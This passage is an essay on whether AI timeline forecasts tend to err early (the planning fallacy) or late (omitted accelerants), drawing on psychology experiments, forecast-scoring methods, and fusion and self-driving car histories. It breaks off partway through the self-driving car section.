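# Planning fallacy or omitted accelerants: which way AI timeline forecasts err, and how to correct them

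## The two biases and how each would show in a record

A timeline forecast puts a date on the arrival of some stated level of AI capability or use. It may be a single median date or a probability distribution over many dates. Past forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. Self-driving cars began carrying paying passengers years after the dates their developers had promised. But when forecasters competed in 2021 to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best AI system to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. (MATH is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems.)

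People thinking of self-driving cars will want to move an AI date later, while those thinking of the MATH benchmark will want to move it earlier. Each correction addresses a real kind of error. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know which error a given type of forecast tends to contain and how large it usually is. Finding that out requires some definitions and a way to score forecasts.

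### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules, and that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

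Their explanation distinguishes what the forecaster knows about the case at hand (the plan, the team, the likely obstacles) from how similar cases turned out. Predicting from the first is now called the inside view, and predicting from the second the outside view. The inside view tends to give dates that are too early because several unlikely mishaps can together make a delay likely. A building opens on time only if no strike, late delivery or bad weather holds it up. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, yet a planner who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely.

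The outside view estimates how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, without trying to foresee particular mishaps. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps, which are choosing a reference class of comparable past cases, establishing the distribution of outcomes in that class, and placing the new project in that distribution. He illustrates the method with Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he could see nothing that made the present team better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

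The core of the planning fallacy is failing to use history one already knows, as the expert did until a colleague asked. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, define it as a confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Backward planning*, a later psychology paper, likewise distinguishes the basic tendency to underestimate durations from the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate even though they realise that similar tasks took longer. A company that names a short date for a kind of machine nobody has built may well be wrong, but its mistake is not obviously the planning fallacy.

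Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a forecast of a new book's sales could draw on books by the same author, books on the same topic or hard-cover novels in general. A broader class provides more data but a looser comparison. They thought some questions had little or no relevant record, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Flyvbjerg, who strongly favours the outside view, concedes that it may fail to predict outcomes that lie beyond all precedent. Advanced AI presents both problems, the choice of class and the lack of precedent. A forecaster who uses large engineering projects as the class would move a predicted date later, while one who uses recent forecasts of benchmark scores may well move the same date earlier, even if both follow the three steps faithfully.

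### The omitted accelerant

An omitted accelerant is a factor that speeds progress but that the forecast left out or undercounted, making the predicted date too late. Psychologists have studied and measured the planning fallacy, but nobody has established a matching tendency under the name "omitted accelerant". The term only labels a kind of error and doesn't imply any theory of why people forecast as they do.

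The label is also too easy to apply afterwards, because a critic with hindsight can always find something that made a result arrive early. It carries more weight when the forecaster wrote down the reasoning in advance. The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the 2021 forecasts, did this for his own 2022 MATH forecast. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared his reasons with what had happened. He had allowed for larger models, better prompting and more specialised training, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data in general. He guessed that this accounted for about 2 percentage points of an 18-point gain.

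So he had omitted an accelerant, yet his forecast still came out slightly too high. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respect. This one had less mathematical material in its specialised training, though he put the resulting loss at only about a point. A forecast can leave out something important and still not be late if its other errors run in the opposite direction.

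The ten-mishaps arithmetic suggests why the two errors might turn up in different places. A construction plan works only if every step goes right, but one success is enough to set a benchmark record, because Steinhardt's question counted the highest credible score by any system. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 65%, and an observer who considers the teams one at a time will again find each success unlikely. This argument is based on the structure of the two problems, not on findings about how forecasters think, but it gives a reason to expect forecasts to be too early for single large projects and too late for fields in which many groups are trying different things.

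### Builders and observers

Builder forecasts come from the people who carry out a project, and observer forecasts come from people who only watch it. The planning fallacy, strictly defined, is an error about one's own task, so it applies only to builders. Observers have no plan of their own to become attached to and no past delays of their own to explain away.

Observers can be biased too, however. In one of the experiments by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and other students, who had seen those predictions, made their own. On average, the predictions of the students doing the work were 1.3 days too early, while the observers' were 1.7 days too late. These figures don't carry over from a week-long assignment to a research field that takes decades, but the study gives a reason not to assume that an outsider's forecast is unbiased.

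Recent AI forecasts include an example of each pattern. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", a claim that *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such statements, rates as mostly false. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI systems would complete half the time. By early March, that forecast looked clearly too conservative. These two cases don't prove a general pattern, and the same person can be both a builder and an observer. A researcher who answers a survey about the whole field builds one small part of it and observes the rest. Someone at an AI company who predicts a competitor's results is, for that purpose, an observer.

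An observer may give an early date because they believed a builder's announcement or misjudged how hard the problem was, so an early date alone does not show the planning fallacy. Reminding such an observer of their own missed deadlines would not help much.

### Measuring a miss in time

The duration ratio is the time an event took divided by the forecast time. If a company says its machine will be ready in four years and it takes six, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5, and the forecast was too early. If the machine takes two years, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, and the forecast was too late. The curriculum team's ratio was between 3.2 and 5.3, depending on whose estimate is used.

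Dividing actual time by forecast time makes unlike cases comparable. Kahneman and Tversky gave similar advice about costs, noting that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than in dollars. Some writers invert the ratio. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article on the Project Management Institute's site, divides forecast by actual. The ordinary mean of these ratios can also mislead. If one project takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.25, as though forecasts ran early overall. The geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, treats the two misses as equal and opposite.

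Many AI forecasts predict a score on a fixed date, not how long a given score will take to reach. The predicted time can still be measured from when the forecast was made to the date for which it predicted the score actually reached. For example, someone might predict in January 2024 that scores on a test will reach 30% by January 2025, 45% by January 2026 and 60% by January 2027. If the score in January 2025 is 45%, the forecast was 15 points too low. The forecaster expected 45% to take two years and it took one, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.5. If the result falls between two predicted values, one can interpolate the date. The 2021 forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% around mid-2025, so by their forecast the June 2022 result came nearly three years early.

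The conversion needs forecasts for several dates, and many forecasters give only one. If a system reached the score some months before the scoring date, the true ratio is even lower than the computed one. If progress falls short of the forecast, the ratio will exceed 1, but it can't be computed until a system reaches the predicted score. When the predicted path is nearly flat, small differences in score also turn into large differences in time. On a path of 88%, 89% and 90% over three years, a result two points above forecast in the first year counts as two years early, although two points may be little more than noise.

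### Outcome percentiles

A duration ratio treats a forecast as a single number, but careful forecasters give a whole distribution. Their forecasts are more fairly judged by the outcome percentile, which is where in that distribution the truth fell. If someone gives a 90% chance that a score will be below 60%, and the score is exactly 60%, the outcome is at their 90th percentile. The 2023 results were unsurprising under Steinhardt's forecasts, falling at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

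A high percentile means that progress outran the forecast if the question asks for a score, but that the event came later than expected if it asks for a date. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress.

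Prieto tests for bias by checking where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions. If a forecaster is unbiased and well calibrated, outcomes will spread evenly, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. One outcome at the 95th percentile is therefore weak evidence of bias, since results at least that high should occur one time in twenty. A run of high outcomes is stronger evidence, because such a forecaster has a 1 in 32 chance of seeing five independent outcomes in a row above the median, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing three in a row above the 90th percentile. Outcomes clustered at one end indicate bias, while clusters at both ends indicate overconfidence with no lean either way. Pooling the questions can hide bias if forecasts of one kind run high and forecasts of another run low, so Prieto also split his questions by category.

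Those sums depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The MATH and MMLU records of June 2023 both relied on OpenAI's GPT-4. Anyone who had underrated that model would probably have missed on both, and the two misses would have been closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A cruder version of the test still works where forecasters gave only single figures. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data and weak models caused the errors in infrastructure forecasts, the errors would average out near zero. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and he concludes that the forecasts were biased as well as inaccurate.

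### Three traps in the evidence

People remember forecasts that failed badly, and a collection of famous failures cannot show how often forecasts fail. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, a famous planning disaster. In 1957 its planners expected to finish in early 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973. Projects that finish on time get less attention. One of the two sets of projects in *Planning for the planning fallacy* shows small, nearly constant time overruns and little or no planning fallacy. The MATH result is famous partly because the forecast missed so badly. The same contest also produced a less famous result, on a benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. Scoring every forecast in a set chosen before the outcomes were known corrects for this selection, but abandoned projects can still go uncounted. The 40% of curriculum teams that gave up have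 no duration ratio, and leaving them out makes the record look better than it was.

Funding causes a different difficulty. "Fifteen years, given the budget we ask for" is a conditional forecast, so if the budget never comes, missing the date does not refute it. Forecasters often leave this condition unstated. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on the understanding that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. It arrived in 1885, after an economic depression and political changes, so the ratio of actual to promised time was 1.4. We can't tell from that ratio whether the engineers had misjudged the work. Flyvbjerg adds that some builders understate costs on purpose to win approval. If a builder shortens a date for the same reason, the date reflects the competition for money rather than what the builder believed. Still, a lack of funding should not excuse every missed date. Projects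 ordinarily run late for several reasons, including running out of money, and anyone estimating when something will actually exist has to count that possibility.

The last mistake to avoid is counting a revised forecast as a scored error. If experts expected some capability in 2060 and now expect it in 2045, the earlier date may have been too late or the new one may be an overreaction, and neither has yet been tested against an outcome. *Hurtling through 2026* also revisits a January prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Amid news of AI-proved theorems, the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found the result more ambiguous when scoring it.

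## Experiments on how people predict durations and growth

People usually underestimate both how long their own tasks will take and how fast compounding quantities will grow. Psychologists have studied these errors in separate experiments, but someone forecasting AI timelines can make both at once, because the date depends on how much work remains and how fast the means of doing it improve.

### Why planners discount the record

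Kahneman and Tversky's account of the planning fallacy circulated as a report in 1977 and was published in 1979. It rests on argument and a few earlier findings, such as a 1970 study in which engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would take. Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a project closely, or being intensely involved in it, makes it seem unique and past projects seem irrelevant. If so, the people who know a project best may be the least inclined to look at how similar ones went.

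They also explained that adding some slack to a schedule rarely fixes it because people anchor on the first estimate and keep the revised one too close to it. Anchoring also narrows the ranges people give. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, and the true value typically fell outside those ranges more than 25% of the time. That is a reason to widen a forecast distribution, but not to move it earlier or later.

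### Students predicting their own work

Buehler and colleagues began their 1994 experiments with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, plus the dates they expected if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. The 33 students who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days from the survey and took 55.5, a duration ratio of 1.64. Their worst-case dates averaged 48.6 days, still too early, with a ratio of 1.14. Fewer than half of the 37 students met their worst-case date. The averages leave out the four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the true ratio is higher.

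Although the estimates were biased, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Multiplying every estimate by 1.64 would have removed the average error without changing the students' order. But nobody knew the multiplier beforehand, and it varied between studies. It was about 1.84 when 104 other students predicted everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and only 1.18 in a third study, of school projects.

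The students seem to have believed their predictions. On average they were 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but only 37% of the projects met the predicted date. To test whether the students were just trying to look diligent, the researchers told some of the 104 that their predictions would be checked for accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest.

In the third study, students thought aloud while they made a prediction. On average, 71% of a student's remarks concerned plans for finishing the project and 3% concerned problems that might arise. Past experience of any kind accounted for 7%, and past problems for about 1%. When the researchers asked, most students could describe an earlier project that had run late. But they gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's, which made it easier to assume the delay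 would not recur.

What people say aloud only partly reveals how they predict. These students seldom mentioned their deadlines, although their predictions followed the deadlines closely. Students who met their dates were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past, but so few students mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a benefit from doing so.

### Making people use their own history

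The fourth study tested whether past experience would improve students' predictions if they had to use it. Each of 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to that habit, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that would happen.

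Recalling the past made little difference by itself. Students who only recalled the past predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, while the control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Students who had to connect their past to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. This result is the paper's main experimental evidence that the outside view can remove the bias.

The exercise didn't make individual predictions more accurate, however. The third group missed by 1.9 days on average, and the control group by 1.8. The exercise made some students too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of students who were still too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues also concede that imagining a gloomier scenario might have had the same effect without any reference to the past.

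The students' memories of past work would also have produced a forecast that was too late. They recalled typically finishing 1.3 days before a deadline. Deadlines averaged about ten and a half days, so a forecast based on that record alone would have been a little over nine days for the tutorial. They took about 6.7 days, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.7. Reference class forecasting can make the same error if the present case moves faster than the past cases did.

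### Observers predicting other people's work

That mismatch helps explain why observers of this assignment predicted finishing times that were too late, with the ratio of 0.80 noted earlier. Each student in the control group had three observers, who knew the deadline and saw the student's plans, recollections of past work, or both.

Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their prediction, while only 2.4% of the students themselves did. Observers also raised possible future problems about four times as often as the students did. Even those who saw only the student's plans predicted 8.0 days when the actual time was 6.8, so the past record can't explain all of their caution. Their caution didn't make them more accurate. They missed by an average of 2.7 days and the students by 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

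The table gives the averages for the main groups in the five studies. The ratios come from these averages, which leave out work that was never finished or that ran past the end of the records.

| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 |
| Thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.14 |
| Academic projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 |
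| Non-academic projects | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 |
| School projects, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 |
| Computer tutorial, control group | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 |
| Computer tutorial, past recalled | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.19 |
| Computer tutorial, past connected to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Computer tutorial, observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.80 |

Buehler and colleagues expected observers to rely on the record, and therefore to predict too early whenever someone takes longer than the record suggests. They did not conclude that observers always predict too late. Extending this to AI is a guess, but it would mean that outsiders who remember decades of slow progress give late dates if the field has since sped up, while those who have only watched a recent burst give early ones.

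### Short tasks and long ones

*Backward planning* notes that later experiments have found people underestimating completion times for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. But the wider research on duration judgements also contains many overestimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed this research and found that people tend to overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate how long large ones take.

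A pattern like that can arise without any optimism. Suppose odd jobs usually take about an hour, and someone who can't tell much about a particular job shades the estimate toward an hour. A job that takes ten minutes might get an estimate of 20, for a ratio of 0.5, and one that takes four hours might get an estimate of three, for a ratio of 1.33. Kahneman and Tversky advise shading toward the average when a case is hard to predict, so these errors could come from a sensible method. The same effect can mislead anyone who scores only the AI milestones that came quickly, because forecasts of those milestones will look too late even if the forecasters were unbiased across all the milestones they considered.

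Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie explain underestimates differently. They argue that people do consult the past but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. If so, written records would correct a forecast better than recollection does. Their account doesn't fit the tutorial experiment neatly, because the students' recollections there implied a later finish than the actual one. However, the researchers in that experiment had asked how close to a deadline the students finished, not how long they worked.

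### Growth that compounds

A different set of experiments suggests one way a forecast could leave out an accelerant. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years. Someone who draws a straight line from the first year's gain adds 1 a year and expects 6. After two years the quantity is at 4 and the line is at 3, so the error looks small at first. The error in timing is very large, because the line takes 31 years to reach 32. If some capability depended on that level, the duration ratio would be 5/31, or 0.16.

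Psychologists use the term exponential growth bias for the tendency to underestimate such growth. In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) had people extrapolate rising series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restates the result with a simple model. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x the number of years, people continue it as though it were y = (αe^(βb))^x. Here β is the share of the growth rate they take into account, and α is a further multiplier that differs from person to person. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

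One illustration is an index that reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the growth continues, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the model predicts that people will intuitively answer about 400, and with β at 0.04 about 180. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found no gain from longer series. It describes the error as applying a constant growth factor that is too small, so people who make it aren't literally drawing a straight line.

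The error shrinks when people see the same process as a decline, for instance as the litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Students did better still when they had to name the year a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, five years ahead, and even the weaker students (at the third quartile) answered between 1980 and 1982. An answer of 1982 mistakes five years for seven, a ratio of 0.71, which is a much smaller error than in the doubling example. Timeline forecasts also involve naming a date, so the most extreme laboratory figures may overstate the problem, although this experiment tested the date question only on falling series.

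*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the much-cited 1975 experiment as flawed research that became canonical, and urges closer scrutiny of it. Later experiments also found that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated case counts for five past days in March 2020. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7% on average.

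Expertise may not protect people much from exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites evidence of the bias among people with advanced training in mathematics. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their answers. The researchers separate arithmetical errors, the only kind a calculator can fix, from misunderstandings of how the growth works.

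Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds for each problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. Professional forecasters can avoid much of the students' error by plotting a trend on a logarithmic scale, but they can still leave out a factor that compounds. If two factors each double the effective resources for research every year, and their effects multiply, resources grow 1,024-fold in five years. A forecaster who counts only one of them will calculate 32-fold growth, even without making an arithmetic mistake.

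Forecasters also should not assume that growth will stay exponential. Schonger and Sele write in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that exponential models can describe the adoption of new technologies, but only for some periods. Timmers and Wagenaar told their subjects to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but a benchmark score has a ceiling of 100%, so someone who extends its early growth indefinitely will predict a date that is too early.

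### What a list of causes does to a probability

The way a forecaster describes an event can also change its predicted date. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people can judge the same event more or less probable depending on how it is described. For example, "death in an accident" includes deaths from traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and every other kind of accident. Listing those components, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, adds nothing to the event, yet people usually judge the longer description more probable. They found that people judge a possibility more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is unpacked.

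Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some machine will exist by 2035, then lists reasons why it might not: an electricity shortage, a market crash, new regulation, or a failed line of research. The list unpacks "not by 2035" into specific causes. If her probability for that outcome rises to 60%, the chance of arrival by 2035 falls to 40% and her median date moves later, even if she already knew about every item. A list of possible accelerants, such as cheaper hardware or a better training method, would instead unpack "by 2035" and move her median date earlier.

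Tversky and Koehler did not test support theory on AI dates, so this application is an inference. Kruger and Evans came closer in a 2004 study of task durations, where they found that breaking a task into its parts reduced the planning fallacy. Their result doesn't mean that listing delays always improves a forecast. A planner who ignored the combined risk of many small mishaps may well need a later date, but one who had already allowed for delay in general could count it twice. For the same reason, a timeline model that lists only delays may give a late date partly because of what its author chose to list.

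Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking forecasters how many of 100 similar projects would finish by a given year might therefore reduce the effect, if they can think of projects that are similar enough.

### From student assignments to a research field

The laboratory evidence shows that people can err in either direction for identifiable reasons, but we can't infer from it which error is larger in forecasts of a whole field over decades. AI forecasters have to account for improving technology and obstacles together, but the duration experiments involved no technology that improved while people waited, and participants in the growth experiments were told to assume that nothing would get in the way.

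The tutorial took an hour, and most students finished it days after receiving it, so their error was largely in predicting when they would start it. In the study of everyday tasks, the actual finishing times of academic projects with deadlines correlated at 0.82 with those deadlines. A research field has no such deadline, and its members may not know how much work is left.

If both errors are present, they can partly cancel. Suppose a capability would arrive in five years if the true trend met no obstacles. A forecaster extrapolates too flatly and predicts ten, with no allowance for setbacks. Setbacks then stretch the five years to eight. The flat extrapolation contributes a factor of 0.5 and the neglected setbacks a factor of 1.6, giving a duration ratio of 0.8. The forecast would look slightly pessimistic despite two large errors, and correcting only one of them would have made it less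 accurate.

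## Dates set by the builders of fusion plants, self-driving cars and AI systems

The builders of fusion plants, self-driving cars and advanced AI have had to set dates for things nobody had made before, often while raising money, whereas a student who misjudges how long a thesis will take has at least seen other people finish one. Most of the builders' dates were too early. How early depends on what counts as having built the technology and, for fusion, on how one treats dates that assumed funding that never came.

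### Fusion dates since 1955

A fusion reactor would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in a very hot gas called a plasma. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, opened an international conference in Geneva by predicting that people would be able to draw energy from controlled fusion within 20 years, as Scientific American reported that October. According to a story in Modern Power Systems, Bhabha answered "Twenty minus two" when someone at the next conference, a couple of years later, asked how long it would take now.

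Amasa Bishop, who directed the secret American fusion programme in the 1950s, hoped for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two" (Arnoux 2014, *When fusion was almost there*). In February 1968, the nuclear engineer David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to a report reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. As of October 2026, no fusion plant supplies a grid.

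However, a collection of hopeful quotations leaves out the builders who were more pessimistic. General Electric showed crowds a working fusion experiment at the 1964 New York World's Fair. A year later, Arnoux writes, the company reviewed its fusion work and concluded that an economically successful fusion plant was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Official US dates for fusion power slipped repeatedly. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traced them through four decades of congressional reports. The Atomic Energy Commission at first expected a demonstration power reactor in the mid-1990s. By 1974 it had moved the date to the late 1990s, and in 1976 Congress heard that the reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. By 1984 the Department of Energy estimated that practical fusion power, a somewhat later stage, was 40 to 50 years away.

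A fusion veteran writing in Physics Today recalls a joke that the fusion reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, and 20 years away when it was 20 years old. By that rule, it would now be about 75 years away. The writer adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to check the joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion was. A straight line fitted to the estimates for a demonstration plant falls by about 2.5 years per decade, which they count as progress. If forecasters had kept to a fixed date, the wait would have fallen by ten years per decade, so the expected date was still moving about 7.5 years later every decade.

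Their curved fit looks more favorable to the field. It gives waits of 19.3, 28.3, 27.8 and 17.8 years for 1993, 2003, 2013 and 2023. These imply expected dates of roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the date may have stopped slipping in the last decade. This evidence is weak, because the researchers counted people who merely repeated the joke as making a forecast, and the straight-line trend isn't statistically significant. Takeda is also chief strategist at a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

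### The 1976 plan and its missing budget

Defenders of the fusion forecasters reply that the dates always depended on a budget, and that the budget never came. Their main exhibit is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The planners described five programmes, which they called Logics, with different levels of funding:

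- Under Logic I, research would continue at an arbitrary level, and a practical fusion system "might never be built".
- Logic II, with slowly growing funds, might produce a demonstration reactor early in the 21st century.
- Logic III, the "aggressive" programme, aimed for the late 1990s.
- Logic IV aimed for the early to mid-1990s.
- Logic V, in which officials would grant every reasonable request at once, aimed for about 1990.

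The planners worked out Logic III in detail. It would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and lead to a reactor in 1998. Strong results from the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic device they thought most promising, would bring the date forward to 1995, and weaker ones would push it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners would reassess, and they gave no date for that case. Their pessimistic date allowed 29 years instead of 22, about 1.3 times as long. The thesis students' worst-case estimates had allowed about 1.4 times as long, which was still too little time.

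Logic III needed $755 million in 1982 and $835 million in 1987, again in 1978 dollars. The administration requested $460 million for 1982 and $333 million for 1987, according to Rowberg, and inflation had made those dollars worth much less. The 1987 request would not have covered even Logic II, which needed $573 million that year.

The administration had already chosen a slower pace in 1976. Congress tried to restore the earlier date with a 1980 law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but never appropriated the money the law authorised. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) attributed its change of priorities to changes in the country's energy and economic circumstances.

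The same thing happened in the 1990s. In March 1990 the heads of several American fusion laboratories signed *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), which set 2020 as the date for a demonstration plant if yearly budgets rose to about $600 million by the middle of the decade. A government advisory committee recommended 2025 on a similar condition. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million in 1996. Dean thinks magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built the test machine the committee wanted. His claim can't be tested, and he has a stake in the argument because he chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan.

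### Fusion projects that did get money

We can't score the 1998 date as a simple miss, but it may still have been unrealistic. The parts of the programme that governments paid for are a fairer test.

In 1976, planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a large machine at Princeton, to start operating in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, so it took about 1.3 times as long as planned.

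In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it might demonstrate the scientific feasibility of fusion by 1980, given adequate funding. The money did arrive, at least for a while. The congressional study *Starpower* shows the yearly budget rising fivefold, from $33.3 million in 1972 to $166.3 million in 1976, not adjusted for inflation. By 1990 the largest experiments had come close to breakeven, the point at which a plasma releases as much fusion energy as the heating puts in. The ratio of actual to forecast time was about 2 if coming close counts as feasibility, and much higher if the plasma had to pass breakeven.

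Another branch of fusion research, which fires lasers at small fuel pellets, had steadier funding from the defence budget. Dean wrote in 2004 that the National Ignition Facility in California aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. In December 2022, the facility first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers had delivered to it.

The international reactor ITER, under construction in southern France, has also kept its funding through large cost increases, although political disputes delayed its start. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2025 as successive dates for its first plasma. In 2024 the project set 2034 as the new date for the start of research. Managers blamed several problems, including the pandemic, cracks in cooling pipes and a halt ordered by the French nuclear regulator. Their explanation closely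 resembles the list of separate mishaps in Kahneman and Tversky's account of delay. But Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports that the director general, Pietro Barabaschi, also said the planning had been "too optimistic".

The move from 2025 to 2034 overstates ITER's latest delay. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2034 start would use a more complete one (ITER 2024). The date for running on deuterium and tritium moved only from 2035 to 2039. Counting from 2016, when the project adopted the earlier schedule, that is 23 years instead of 19, a ratio of 1.2 if the new date holds. The same calculation with 2034 and 2025 gives a ratio of 2.

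Workers at ITER installed the sixth of nine large reactor modules in July 2026, almost half a year ahead of schedule, according to Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The project's target dates of 2034 and 2039 have not changed.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Outcome by October 2026 | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha: energy from controlled fusion | 1955 | 1975 | No power plant | At least 3.5 |
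| Rose: fusion on the grid | 1968 | 1993–2003 | No power plant | At least 1.7 |
| Scientific feasibility | 1971 | 1980 | Near breakeven by 1990 | About 2 |
| Princeton test reactor starts | 1976 | 1981 | Started December 1982 | 1.3 |
| Demonstration reactor, Logic III | 1976 | 1998 | Not built, funding withheld | At least 2.3 |
| Laser ignition of a pellet | 2004 | About 2010 | December 2022 | About 3 |
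| ITER's first plasma | 2006 | 2016 | None yet | At least 2 |

The funded projects took roughly 1.3 to 3 times as long as planned. Multiplying the 22 years in Logic III by those factors gives a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2042. So even with its full budget, the programme would probably have missed 1998, and we can't infer from the absence of a reactor today how much of the delay to blame on Congress. This range is based on only a handful of projects, each easier than a power plant.

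Some of the funding shortfall may have been a result of slow progress as well as a cause of it. Rowberg suggests that Congress treated the programme differently once members realised that a commercial plant was at least several decades away.

Private firms have brought new money to fusion and set earlier dates. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. The American company Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018, first planned to run its test machine in 2025 and later moved the date to 2027. If the machine meets the new date, its ratio will be about 1.3, similar to that of the Princeton machine.

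### Three kinds of arrival for self-driving cars

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, began inviting Phoenix-area residents to take rides with an employee behind the wheel. If those rides count, Brin was right, with a duration ratio of 0.9. But the public could not hail a Waymo with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, and measured to that date the ratio is 1.6.

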